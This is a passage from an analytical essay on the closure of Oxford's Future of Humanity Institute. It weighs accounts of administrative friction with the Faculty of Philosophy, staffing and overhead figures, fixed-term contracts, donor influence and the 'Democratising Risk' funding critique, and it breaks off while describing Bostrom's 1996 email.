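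In 2011, FHI's staff blamed much of their trouble on the Faculty's head of administration, whom they saw as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh set out to get to know him, and the two began meeting once a month to work out how FHI could do what it wanted. Nearly all of it turned out to be possible. Sometimes FHI had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring, or tell someone who needed to know. When it didn't, it caused the administrator a great deal of extra work.

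After that, the administrator regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet its deadlines. One Easter Monday, a public holiday, he used Oxford's authority to help a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport with a visa problem. Ó hÉigeartaigh is sure that no other administrator in Oxford was working that day.

The story is persuasive because FHI's behaviour changed while the administrator and, as far as anyone has said, the rules did not. But Ó hÉigeartaigh is describing his own success, and the administrator has not published his version. Two colleagues who are more critical of Oxford do agree that Ó hÉigeartaigh was good at the job. Sandberg calls him "very capable", and Flynn credits his careful diplomacy with helping the institute survive.

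The story also suggests that the trouble began early. FHI already regarded the Faculty's chief administrator as an enemy in 2011, seven years before the change of chair that several staff members blamed. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks he partly rescued FHI's relationships with both the Faculty and the Oxford Martin School, at least temporarily. FHI had therefore strained relations even with the School, its main funder at the time.

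### Cups, fonts and a SIM card

Ó hÉigeartaigh's main complaint is that FHI fought too many battles. He argues that an institute that is going to be strange in one important way should usually try to be easy to deal with in others. FHI needed freedom to pursue strange ideas, but according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, Bostrom was also stubborn about a huge range of less important things, from expensive cups to fonts, and refused to follow procedures that would not have got in the way of the research. These disputes took up a lot of time on both sides. Over the years, they also eroded goodwill, which made it harder for FHI to get cooperation when it mattered.

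The breaches others describe are also small. Besides the use of Gmail and the missing risk assessments, Ough reports that FHI once bought a SIM card to make a visitor's stay in England easier. Nobody cancelled it afterwards, and the Faculty disapproved of having to pay the continuing monthly charges.

Nobody has shown that such breaches led to the freeze, and a hiring ban would be an unlikely response to people using Gmail. The breaches may have made Faculty officers less willing to trust FHI with larger requests, but the main evidence for this is Ó hÉigeartaigh's testimony. One former staff member told Ough that Bostrom was "an extreme stickler for rules", but was describing how he behaved during his suspension. Bostrom could have followed a direct order strictly and still have resisted routine procedures that he thought pointless.

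Bostrom's working habits can't have helped. According to Ough, he spent six months of each year with his wife and son in Montreal. In Oxford he arrived in the afternoon and worked into the small hours. His staff avoided interrupting him, and Tanya Singh, at times his executive assistant, knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years. By all accounts he spent little time on relations with the Faculty. Someone else had to do that work and have enough influence over Bostrom to stop him from starting unnecessary fights. Ó hÉigeartaigh says he could regularly talk Bostrom out of ideas he thought foolish or needlessly annoying to the University, though he found it stressful. He suspects his successors found this harder, but he knows little of the details.

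### The resignation letter

Owen Cotton-Barratt made a similar criticism from inside the institute, years after Ó hÉigeartaigh had left. He made it in his resignation letter of August 2021, which he addressed to Bostrom and shared with FHI's staff and some of its allies. Ough, who has read the letter, calls it gentle in tone but serious. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the University, and that this had harmed the institute.

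The letter eventually reached the Faculty, though Cotton-Barratt did not send it there. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and attributed it to a culture of extreme openness among effective altruists. He said it "set us back administratively by about a year."

The freeze was already in force by then, so the letter can't have caused it, though it may have prolonged it. Bostrom's estimate also implies that FHI had been making some progress with the Faculty by 2021, although neither he nor Ough says what it was. Bostrom's reply, at least as Ough reports it, addresses the harm the letter did when the Faculty saw it, but not whether Cotton-Barratt was right.

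Cotton-Barratt told Ough in 2024 that he had written the letter to help the institute improve, and that Bostrom had done "a great job building FHI". This makes him a more credible critic, since he does not seem to have written it out of a grudge. Miles Brundage, who worked at FHI for two years, wrote that he felt very conflicted about criticising its management in public, because Bostrom had hired him and he had benefited from Bostrom's work. Much of his concern was about mentorship. Like the lack of management and support that jtm complained about, this was a problem inside the institute, so it is weaker evidence of how FHI treated the Faculty.

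As a remedy, senior staff discussed whether Bostrom could continue to direct the research while a chief executive took over management, but FHI never made the change. In 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested a similar arrangement, with a second director who had real power.

### What Sandberg concedes

Sandberg blames the Faculty for suffocating FHI, but his history also contains a short section headed "Where we failed". There he writes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to build a stable long-term relationship with the Faculty. He says FHI several times made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of the University because it misjudged how they would take a message, and he recommends finding friendly local people who can act as translators. He also thinks FHI somewhat failed to replace its informal early structure as it grew.

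These admissions are credible because Sandberg was loyal to FHI to the end and had no obvious reason to invent them. However, he doesn't say which messages went wrong or whether any came shortly before the freeze. His account of FHI's culture suggests the neglect was partly deliberate. He lists organisational politics among the things FHI played down, along with credentials and mainstream acceptance, and says it held very few planning meetings. Yet he advises anyone who wants to start another FHI to shield researchers from the bureaucracy without ignoring institutional politics.

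### Intellectual integrity, process and relationships

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks that FHI's defenders use "integrity" and "independence" to cover several different things:

- intellectual vision and integrity, which includes working on unusual questions under pressure to do something more conventional
- following the host's administrative process, such as getting the right approvals and informing the right people
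- managing relationships with the officials who run that process

He accepts that these sometimes overlap, but says they often overlapped very little in practice. If so, FHI could have given way on most procedures and spent much more time with administrators without changing its research.

This is clearly right about most of his examples. A risk assessment for a conference trip doesn't affect what the researcher says there, and the choice of font doesn't affect any argument about superintelligence.

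Hiring is different because the Faculty's appointment panels and the barriers to senior recruits from other disciplines affected who could work at FHI. Even if FHI had followed every step without complaint, the process would have changed who its researchers were, and so what research it produced. A director who cared only about intellectual independence would have had good reason to fight it.

The way he fought it still mattered, because panels and heads of department use their judgement and are probably more willing to take a risk on an unusual candidate when they trust the institute that wants to hire them. FHI recruited Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety in 2011 and 2012, before the subject had much academic standing. Ó hÉigeartaigh was looking after relations with the Faculty in those years. Sandberg doesn't say that Ó hÉigeartaigh's diplomacy helped, but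 the process evidently did not exclude everyone who worked on strange topics.

After the freeze began, following the procedure correctly was no longer enough to get a post approved. FHI could hire only when negotiation eased the restrictions, so its ability to choose researchers depended almost entirely on a relationship that was by then very bad. Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning about wasted goodwill is most convincing here, because FHI had used up most of its goodwill on small things by the time it needed permission to hire.

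### Did stubbornness protect the research?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, challenged Ó hÉigeartaigh in the discussion that followed the closure. He argued that universities constantly pressure unusual institutes to become conventional, and that most institutes give in. Bostrom did not, and FHI kept producing important ideas for longer than any comparable institution Habryka could think of, so Habryka considered it more of a success than a failure. He also thought the University had bullied FHI, and that FHI should have fought back harder, for instance by threatening to leave before the University smothered it. As evidence that giving in is worse, he pointed to Cambridge's centres, which he thinks have done more harm than good.

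Ó hÉigeartaigh had already accepted part of this in 2023, when he wrote that FHI could not have come into being under anyone but Bostrom, and that the stubbornness behind its success also contributed to its problems. After FHI closed, he added that Bostrom had made some correct decisions that he himself would not have had the courage to stick to, but he wished Bostrom had been more selective about when to be stubborn.

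Habryka could reply that people can't choose where to be stubborn, and that someone who gives in easily over forms and fonts may also give in when a committee wants safer research. But Carla Cremer, the former research scholar who criticised FHI's work, told Ough that stubbornness is a quality you might want in a philosopher, but perhaps not in the head of an institute that has to navigate a deeply political landscape. If she is right, FHI needed to give someone else the authority to deal with the University, rather than change Bostrom's character.

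FHI's own history partly supports this idea. Bostrom wrote most of *Superintelligence* while Ó hÉigeartaigh was meeting the Faculty's administrator every month, so better relations with the Faculty evidently did not stop FHI from doing its best-known work. Habryka's argument shows at most that stubbornness about research was valuable, and he gives no example of a dispute over procedure that protected an idea.

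Habryka said from the start that he lacked context and would change his mind on hearing from people who had been there. He partly did so after Ó hÉigeartaigh answered him and after private conversations with others from FHI. He still thought the University had done some unreasonable things, but he became more sympathetic to the view that FHI had shown too little empathy and practicality towards its host, and that this had harmed both.

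Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that Bostrom should learn to work with Oxford or leave, and Habryka wanted FHI to threaten to leave. Despite their disagreement, neither recommended what FHI did, which was to stay for years while its relationship with Oxford kept getting worse.

### Could diplomacy have worked later?

Flynn agrees that relations with the Faculty needed careful work, but he divides the blame differently. He also did this work during his three and a half years at FHI, and compared it to being caught "between a belt grinder and another bigger belt grinder." He still said that people should give weight to Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, even against his own experience. Flynn was at FHI in 2017, after Ó hÉigeartaigh had left, so he may have dealt with a more hostile Faculty, and both could be right about the years they were there.

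FHI had also become much harder to manage. A monthly conversation with one official might be enough for a small institute, but by 2019 FHI was trying to fill many more posts at once. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg writes that a growing organisation must also scale up its relationships with its surroundings. A commenter on the LessWrong post *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down 2005 2024* had heard that much of the friction came from hiring many junior people, which the University disliked. Another commenter called this misleading or only a small part of the story, and neither offered evidence. If the rumour is even partly true, some of the conflict was about FHI's expansion itself, and treating the University more courteously would not have resolved it.

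The head of administration could help with deadlines, visas and procedures because these were part of his job. Lifting a freeze on the whole institute would probably have required agreement from more senior people, and by then each side was assuming the worst about the other's actions. Ó hÉigeartaigh compares this stage to a failing marriage and doubts that his earlier approach would still have worked. He was still trying to find solutions with Oxford as late as 2022, when he worked at Cambridge and had no authority over FHI, but the freeze stayed in place.

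## The view that the two organisations were badly matched

FHI and the Faculty might have fallen out even if everyone involved had been capable and well-meaning. FHI was a fast-growing research institute with its own money, inside a small department that mainly taught and studied philosophy. Ough thinks the basic problem was that the two organisations judged the value of their work differently. Bostrom says the reason Oxford gave him was that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, which is also not a criticism of anyone in particular.

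### How large FHI was

Ough writes that FHI had become larger than the body that housed it. The University of Oxford's budget for 2018/19, the year Open Philanthropy's largest award began, suggests that this is only roughly true. The Faculty had the equivalent of 41.1 full-time academics paid from University funds, slightly more than FHI's peak of around 40 staff. But the Faculty had the equivalent of 111.7 full-time staff in total, including those of FHI and other research groups, so FHI was probably a little over a third of the whole.

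Philosophy was still unusual in having 54.9 academics on outside money, more than any other part of the Humanities Division. History had 40.7, though it had twice as many University-funded academics as Philosophy. The budget does not show how many of the 54.9 worked for FHI.

FHI's funding was also very large relative to its host's income. The Faculty expected a total income of £9.3 million that year, including £3.1 million for externally funded research by all its groups. At its maximum, Open Philanthropy's award was worth nearly half the Faculty's total budgeted income each year. Yet FHI's researchers did not have to teach, so the institute could grow a great deal without reducing the workload of the Faculty's own philosophers.

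### What counted as good work

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty's "currency" was often-cited, peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world." An academic from another Oxford department had the impression that the philosophers had a low opinion of FHI.

Bowerman's contrast is slightly overstated, because FHI also published in journals, and other academics cited some of its work very widely. Sandberg lists papers in *Risk Analysis*, *Scientific Reports* and *Global Policy*, and says that a programme connected with FHI produced Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's well-known estimate that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation. But none of this appeared in philosophy journals. A philosopher who can judge a paper on ethics may be unable to judge an estimate of the natural rate of human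 extinction based on fossil evidence. The Faculty may therefore have had trouble recognising FHI's best work, whether or not it cared about the subject.

The gap seems to have widened as FHI became richer. While FHI was short of money, its members felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise. Later donors attached fewer conditions, so FHI had to satisfy fewer academic grant committees. This gave its researchers the freedom they wanted but made the institute look less and less like the rest of the Faculty.

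GPI survived longer in the same Faculty, and Ough describes it as less zany and "more academically legible". This fits Bowerman's explanation, but GPI also had different leaders and had not spent years arguing with the Faculty's administrators.

### Who did the administration

A large research grant can burden a small department because it mainly pays for researchers, while the department's existing staff have to do the work of employing them. For each post, the staff must follow Oxford's whole hiring procedure, from the business case to the end of the contract. FHI's short-term visitors and small donations from the public probably added to this work.

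The Faculty had very few people to do this. In 2018/19 it had the equivalent of 8.6 full-time non-academic staff on University funds, who also had to support its teaching and its other research groups. The University of Oxford's budget makes it possible to compare Philosophy with other humanities faculties:

| Faculty | University-funded academics | Externally funded academics | University-funded non-academic staff | Academics per non-academic |
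|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 41.1 | 54.9 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| English | 60.6 | 25.5 | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| History | 85.6 | 40.7 | 20.1 | 6.3 |
| Classics | 43.3 | 35.8 | 13.0 | 6.1 |

Each non-academic employee in Philosophy had nearly twice as many academics to support as one in History, which makes Oxford's explanation much more believable.

However, the Faculty also had 7.1 non-academic staff paid from external funding, who probably included FHI's operations team. If they are counted, Philosophy had about six academics for each non-academic, close to the figure for the other faculties. FHI's operations staff could do much of the preparation, but they could not approve a post or sign an employment contract. The Faculty was therefore mostly short of people with the authority to act for it. More staff inside FHI could have made this shortage worse if they prepared requests faster than the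 Faculty could deal with them.

Much of the responsibility fell on one senior post, which Ó hÉigeartaigh's ally held in 2011. The Faculty advertised it again seven months after FHI closed. The University of Oxford's *Head of Administration and Finance* (2024) offered £55,636 to £64,228 a year to run the day-to-day non-academic management of the whole Faculty.

### Who pays for the administration

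A project's direct costs include researchers' salaries and travel. Its indirect costs are its share of the university's other spending, including personnel administration, finance, buildings and legal work. British universities add the two to get the full economic cost, which the University of Reading's *Introduction to full economic costing* defines as the full cost to the university of undertaking the activity, including space, central services and depreciation.

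Universities adopted the method after a national review found that sponsors were paying too little for research of every kind and that universities had invested too little in their infrastructure. The government provided more money in 2002, on condition that universities charged research sponsors more.

UKRI, the main public funder of research in Britain, asks applicants to base their requests on the full economic cost, of which its research councils typically pay 80%. Wonkhe's *What's driving low levels of full economic cost recovery in research* reports that universities frequently recover less than this.

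Charities pay a smaller share of the cost of the research they fund than the research councils do. The latest official figures are in *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026), published by the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator. Universities in England and Northern Ireland recovered 55.8% of the full economic cost of research for UK charities, compared with 69.8% for the research councils. The charity figure for the whole United Kingdom was 55.9%. Universities cover the gap partly with a general government research grant, which came to £2.1 billion in England and Northern Ireland, and partly with surpluses from other activities. Teaching that the government does not fund, mostly of overseas students, produced a surplus of £3.6 billion.

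Open Philanthropy is American, so the UK charity figure would not have included its grants. The Office for Students groups overseas charities with companies in a category called "Industry", where universities recovered 76.5% of their costs. Companies may well pay much more than foundations do, so this figure is weak evidence about grants like FHI's.

Open Philanthropy's *Policy on Indirect Costs* is more useful. It limited a university's indirect costs to 10% of direct costs, so a grant with $100 of direct costs could include at most $10 of indirect costs. The policy was in force by April 2024, but it doesn't list a start date, and it is unclear whether the same limit applied to FHI's 2018 award. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* keeps the 10% limit under the funder's new name.

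A limit of 10% is low, though a donor understandably wants its money to pay for the research it chose and not for a university's general expenses. The Ford Foundation, another large American funder, once had the same rate for project grants. In a statement reproduced by the University of California Office of the President, Ford criticised funders who refuse to pay the real costs of projects, and admitted that it had been among the "willing participants in this charade."

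Oxford's budget suggests that the Faculty of Philosophy did recover unusually little in overheads, the payments that funders make towards indirect costs. In 2018/19 it expected about £7 in overheads for every £100 of externally funded research, while the rest of the Humanities Division expected about £34. At that higher rate, Philosophy would have received about £840,000 more a year. It could not have kept all of this for its own office, because it also had to pay the University an infrastructure charge, which was £2.3 million that year. These figures are budgeted, not actual, and cover all the Faculty's research groups. Still, they indicate that the Faculty had a lot of externally funded research and very little income to support it.

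### An illustration in pounds

FHI's accounts with Oxford are not public, so the following example only illustrates what a 10% limit could mean for a university that employs five postdoctoral researchers for a year.

The University of Oxford (2026) estimates that such a researcher costs between £50,501 and £61,363 a year, including tax and pension contributions. Five researchers at £54,882 each, a point near the middle of the scale, would cost £274,410. Another £25,590 for travel and events brings the direct costs to £300,000.

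Overheads are harder to estimate. Oxford Brookes, a different university in the same city, puts them at roughly £75,000 a year for each full-time researcher in its guidance on *Research funding*. The University of Oxford's rate may differ.

| | Foundation with a 10% limit | Research council paying 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| Overheads | £375,000 | £375,000 |
| Full economic cost | £675,000 | £675,000 |
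| Funder pays | £330,000 | £540,000 |
| University covers | £345,000 | £135,000 |

The foundation pays 49% of the full cost, somewhat less than the national average for UK charities.

Much of the £345,000 gap is a share of libraries, computer systems and buildings that the university would maintain anyway, and FHI's donors paid for some of its office space separately, so the department would not face a new bill for that amount. The more practical question is whether £30,000 in overheads would pay for the extra administration. A junior administrator at Oxford costs roughly £46,000 a year, so the £30,000 would cover about two-thirds of one, if the department could keep all of it and spend it on nothing else.

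An institute eight times as large, with 40 researchers, would bring in £240,000 in overheads, enough to pay for about five junior administrators on the same generous assumption. Five more people would have made a big difference to an office of 8.6. So even a 10% rate might have paid for the help the Faculty needed, if the University had let the Faculty keep the money and the Faculty had used it to hire.

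The limit also did not apply to staff funded directly by a grant. Open Philanthropy defined indirect costs as general expenses that a university does not allocate to a specific project, so an administrator who worked only on FHI's posts and payments could presumably have counted as a direct cost. The funder was willing to pay for administration, as its $400,000 grant through an outside charity showed. But there is no public evidence that the Faculty asked for administrators of its own funded this way, or that anyone offered them.

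### Short contracts

FHI's way of employing people added to the work. Its contracts of two or three years let it hire people who might not work out, and Sandberg estimated that it offered only about 30% of them an extension. Some of the others held posts that were always meant to end, such as those of the research scholars. Short contracts suited FHI's kind of research, because it is hard to tell in advance who will be good at work with no established method.

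But a department has to do far more hiring when people leave every few years. Suppose an institute has 40 staff on contracts of two or three years and extends 30% of the contracts that run out. Between 13 and 20 contracts would end each year, and the institute would need to fill about 9 to 14 posts to stay the same size. A department of 40 philosophers who each stayed for 40 years, as in Bostrom's caricature, would fill an average of one a year. FHI therefore created much more work for the Faculty than its size alone would suggest.

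The University also had legal duties as the employer. British law treats the end of a fixed-term contract without renewal as a dismissal. In FHI's last decade, employees with two years' service could generally claim unfair dismissal, so the University needed a fair reason and a fair procedure even when a contract ran out. These employees could also qualify for redundancy pay. Under regulations from 2002, someone who has spent four years on successive fixed-term contracts normally becomes permanent at the next renewal, unless the employer can justify another fixed term.

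A researcher who stayed at FHI for two three-year contracts would have had a strong claim to a permanent job at Oxford. If the donor then stopped paying, the University would have had to find the researcher other work or make them redundant. FHI's leaders could reasonably regard an extension as a reward for good research, but an administrator's job was to consider who would pay the salary in five years' time.

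Short contracts also had disadvantages for FHI. Sandberg says they selected for people who truly loved the work, "as opposed to careerists". But a mid-career academic with a family might love the work and still refuse to leave a permanent post for a three-year contract. FHI could offer freedom from teaching, but not job security. This may be another reason why it struggled to recruit senior researchers, besides the Faculty's reluctance to appoint people from other disciplines. Sandberg himself writes that long-term research needs stability, which is difficult to achieve when most staff expect to leave within three years.

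### Why a freeze?

A poor match between FHI and the Faculty explains a good deal of the friction. It explains why a small office was slow, why philosophers might not have wanted to spend much time on FHI's appointments, and why the friction got worse as the institute grew. It also fits Oxford's public statement about "structures", in which the university did not accuse FHI of anything. FHI's size can't explain all of the friction, though, since the institute and the Faculty's administrators were already at odds in 2011, when it was small.

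The fundraising freeze is understandable as a response to a shortage of staff, since the Faculty had little reason to accept money for posts it could not fill. A short pause in hiring would also have made sense, especially after two years of rapid growth.

The length of the freeze is harder to explain. The Faculty could have capped FHI's size and let it replace people who left. By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size and should have been much less work for the Faculty, yet the freeze continued. The Faculty may have worried that FHI would grow again as soon as it could, since donors were ready to pay, but a firm cap would have prevented that too.

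A larger administrative charge was another possibility. Open Philanthropy's published limit might have ruled out a much higher general rate, but the funder could still have paid directly for staff in the Faculty's office. If the Faculty proposed this and FHI or its funder refused, the freeze would look much more reasonable. Lack of capacity would be a poor excuse, however, if the Faculty turned down such an offer from the funder.

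The University could also have moved FHI to a department with more administrators. FHI discussed a transfer to Physics, which had 110 non-academic staff on University funds in 2018/19, although many of them presumably ran laboratories and workshops. The budget does not show that Physics had staff to spare, but the department already managed 228 academics on outside money, about four times as many as Philosophy.

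GPI is the hardest case to explain if the Faculty simply had too few staff. GPI kept hiring through the same approvals, so the Faculty must have had some capacity for a donor-funded institute. The difference in what the two institutes produced may explain why GPI fared better, because overworked people tend to give their time to work they understand and value. This could have happened without anyone wishing FHI harm. But it would still mean that the Faculty chose which institute got its limited capacity, and Oxford has never explained why GPI took priority.

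## The view that the university was right to assert control

Oxford may also have had a principled reason to restrict FHI, because a university has to answer for what its institutes do. Oxford has never publicly defended the freeze on this ground, and Chris Timpson, who became the Faculty's chair in 2018, declined to comment when Ough asked for an interview. Anyone making the University's case has to build it from its published rules, the memories of FHI staff and criticism of the way private donors fund research on existential risk.

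If a researcher at FHI mistreated a colleague or published careless advice about a pandemic, the University, as the employer, would have had to deal with it, and Open Philanthropy could not have done so in its place. An employer with this responsibility needs to be able to refuse an appointment or slow an institute's growth, even when the institute already has the money.

Open Philanthropy was concerned that FHI's junior researchers had too little supervision, but it still offered to pay for many more of them. A faculty that saw the same problem could reasonably have wanted FHI to stop growing until it had enough senior people to supervise the junior ones. Nobody has shown that this was the Faculty's reason, but it would have been a good reason for a pause.

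### What a donor may ask for

The University of Oxford accepts money only if it "will not have an influence on decision making at the University". Guidelines that Christ Church adopted from the University in 2020 also forbid soliciting funding that is reasonably likely to lead to "actual or perceived influence" over its decisions.

Taken literally, this would exclude almost every large gift, since a donor who pays for five posts in biosecurity has influenced what the University does. A more sensible reading is that donors can choose what to pay for, and the University can accept or refuse, but donors get no further say in how it runs itself. Oxford also applies this idea in its *Policy Governing Gifts from Families of Current and Prospective students*, which requires its committees to be satisfied that a student's relatives are not trying to use a gift to gain improper influence. The University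 of Nottingham has a similar rule in its *Gift Acceptance Policy* (2020), under which a gift agreement should not give the donor any influence over who receives an appointment or a scholarship.

The rule matters because if a donor can bargain over how much independence an institute has, the institute's staff will learn to take their disputes to the donor, and the department's decisions will bind only groups without a rich supporter. The donor can also leave at any time, and the University would still have the staff and its legal duties to them. Disputes over donors' influence at George Mason and Yale suggest that the danger is real.

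Donors still have legitimate interests. In its Donor Charter, the University of Oxford promises to tell them how it intends to use their money, to update them on the work and on recruitment to any academic post they support, and to discuss alternatives if its priorities change and it can no longer use a restricted gift as intended. A large donor could have expected these ordinary courtesies even before the charter existed.

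On these terms, Open Philanthropy could properly have asked Oxford how much of its 2018 award remained unspent, why the posts were empty and when hiring would resume. It could have offered to pay for more administrators, or said it would give no more while the freeze lasted, since a foundation has no duty to keep paying for posts that nobody is allowed to fill. But Open Philanthropy could not properly have chosen the researchers or asked Oxford to exempt FHI from its employment rules.

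### The approach to the vice-chancellor

FHI's request to its largest donor was harder to justify. It asked Open Philanthropy to suggest to Oxford's vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. Former staff told Ough that the University did not welcome this.

Ough doesn't date the approach, but he describes it after the start of the freeze and before Cotton-Barratt's resignation in August 2021. If that was the order of events, the approach can't have caused the freeze, though it may have made the University less willing to lift it. Ough doesn't report what Open Philanthropy said, and his account of Oxford's reaction comes only from FHI's side.

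The wording of Open Philanthropy's request matters because any donor may ask why the people it has agreed to pay for can't start work, whereas a request for autonomy concerns who governs part of the University. If Open Philanthropy hinted that future grants depended on the answer, Oxford's own guidelines gave the vice-chancellor a reason to refuse. Even without a hint, a request from the source of most of FHI's money would have put some pressure on the University, and the guidelines cover perceived as well as actual influence.

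FHI's position is understandable, since its staff had lost faith in the Faculty and people who think their department is treating them unfairly should be able to appeal to someone above it. But Bostrom and his senior colleagues could have made that appeal themselves, as employees. Involving the donor turned a complaint about administration into a question of whether a donor could buy an exemption from the Faculty's authority. The approach to the vice-chancellor may have been one of the misjudged messages that Sandberg admits to.

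### Whose academic freedom?

Oxford's definition of academic freedom would give FHI's defenders little help if they argued that the institute needed autonomy to protect that freedom. Under the University of Oxford's *Code of Practice on Freedom of Speech* (2026), academic freedom belongs to individual academic staff, who may question received wisdom and put forward unpopular opinions, including about the University, without risking their jobs. The code dates from almost two years after FHI closed, but the University says that the code does not change its earlier position, and British law has protected academic freedom since at least 1988.

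Academic freedom could protect an FHI researcher who wrote a strange paper about superintelligence, but it would not give an institute the right to grow, to control its own appointments or to answer to someone other than its faculty.

The same principle would have limited what the Faculty could do. The code covers both appointments and reappointments, and counts people on fixed-term contracts as staff. If the Faculty had let FHI's contracts lapse because it disliked the researchers' ideas, it would have violated the principle that Oxford says it has long held. Former staff suspected hostility, but nobody has produced evidence that the Faculty objected to a particular idea.

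### "Democratising Risk"

In his history, Sandberg presents donors as protectors of free inquiry. He writes that generous, unrestricted money from a foundation "aligned with FHI's mission" let the institute expand its research as it thought best. One of FHI's own researchers suggested in a paper that this alignment might be a problem.

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach to existential risk. Carla Zoe Cremer was at FHI, and Luke Kemp was at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They described the approach as a combination of three beliefs:

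- transhumanism
- total utilitarianism, which holds that we should maximise the total amount of well-being, including that of people who might exist in the future
- strong longtermism, which holds that in some situations we should choose whatever is best for the very long-run future

Cremer and Kemp argued that these beliefs had shaped the field's basic definitions. Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. They pointed out that this definition put a future in which people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They suspected that few people would agree. They cited a survey in which less than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist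 association, 90% of the 760 respondents were male.

Cremer and Kemp argued that researchers who want to advise all of humanity take a risk when they rely on one uncommon moral view, though they did not claim that unpopular beliefs must be false. They wanted researchers to study how catastrophes happen separately from the ethics of extinction, borrow more from established methods of risk assessment, and make policy recommendations more democratic.

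They also worried that the approach could justify dangerous policies. Their main example was Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that there may be a level of technology that would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world coordinates in the right way. They read his paper as an argument for extreme surveillance and policing. Critics replied that Bostrom had presented the idea only as a hypothesis and had discussed the dangers of surveillance at length. Cremer answered that he had published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, so it should be judged by how readers would take it. The critics seem right about what Bostrom wrote, but Cremer's reply gives a host university a fair reason to care how its institutes present speculative work to governments.

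### The influence of a few funders

Cremer and Kemp also listed who paid for the field. By their count, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI by December 2021, not all of it about existential risk. It had also given $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. The Future of Life Institute had started with $10 million from Elon Musk, and the technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn had co-founded Kemp's own centre. They added that Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had published essays that strongly echoed the techno-utopian approach.

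A funder in this position can shape AI safety research without telling anyone what to conclude. It can support people whose judgement it trusts, and they will often share its assumptions. Others may then avoid topics they think the funder would dislike.

Cremer and Kemp's figures show that a few donors gave the field a great deal of money and that one important funder shared its dominant outlook, but they don't show that funding changed anyone's findings. The ideas also came before most of the money. Bostrom published his main early papers on existential risk in 2002 and 2003, more than a decade before Open Philanthropy's first large grant to FHI, so the funder may have supported the research because it found the arguments convincing.

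Concentrated funding could still have made it harder for alternatives to develop. Cremer and Kemp counted 1,046 citations for two of Bostrom's papers and only 24 for one of the few papers proposing a different framework. That comparison is weak, as they partly acknowledge, because the alternative was published only in 2018. Comparing the proposals that funders accepted with those they rejected would be a much better test.

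### Pressure not to publish

Cremer's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, described how colleagues received the paper (Cremer, 2021). The published version was the 28th. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, about half of whom she and Kemp had chosen because they expected them to be sceptical. She wrote that she and Kemp had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it.

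According to Cremer, some reviewers tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared that the paper would offend important funders. Senior scholars, whom she did not name, told her and Kemp in private that people who criticized effective altruism's central figures could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified, but that a field in which people had this fear was "neither free nor fair".

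Several funders replied in the same discussion. The philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the best-known effective altruists, said he was sorry and offered to help fund detailed criticism of the movement's ideas. Another grantmaker wrote that the paper would not count as a "black mark" against its authors or their institutions. A commenter from Open Philanthropy said that whoever had predicted the funders' anger had not spoken for that organization. The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, said it wanted to fund critiques too.

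Other readers blamed the paper itself. One called it poorly argued, mainly because it covered too much and did not address obvious counterarguments, and asked whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined". Cremer said that Ó hÉigeartaigh had called a draft polemical and advised the pair to focus on one part of it. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that he was on leave and had not read the final version, which he imagined was much better than the draft. A later commenter wrote that Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist turned prominent critic of the movement, had originally been a third author. If so, some reviewers may have been reacting to Torres's public attacks as much as to the argument.

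The funders' replies are reassuring, but they were public statements made under criticism, and they can't show how a grantmaker would treat the next application. Cremer also did not report that any funder had threatened her. The best-supported conclusion is that some researchers censored themselves, or advised others to, because they depended on a few donors. One anonymous commenter in the discussion expected open disagreement to ruin their chances of a job or grant from the movement's organisations.

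Another commenter pointed out that it is hard to distinguish judging research to be bad from disagreeing with its conclusions. Funders shouldn't have to pay for bad work, but when nearly all the money comes from people with similar views, a critic who keeps getting rejected can't tell whether funders think the work is bad or just disagree with it. More funders would help, provided they don't all defer to one another.

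A university can help too, because it can bring in judges who don't depend on the donor. FHI disliked having to satisfy outsiders on its appointment panels, but from Cremer and Kemp's point of view that was an advantage. Still, Cremer was at FHI when she published the paper, so the institute evidently had room for at least one serious critic. The reforms she proposed in her post were also aimed at the movement and its funders. She asked for more diverse funding and protection for whistleblowers, not for universities to have more power over their institutes. The paper, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), came out as a chapter of a book on global risk in September 2024, according to its publisher's page.

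### The 1996 email

A university also has its reputation to consider, and FHI attracted bad publicity from late 2022. In 1996, as a 23-year-old student, Bostrom had written to a transhumanist mailing list in a discussion of offensive ways of communicating. He wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and that he liked this sentence and thought it was true. He said that he did not dislike Black people or think it fair to treat them badly, but he used a racial slur to describe how most people would interpret the sentence.

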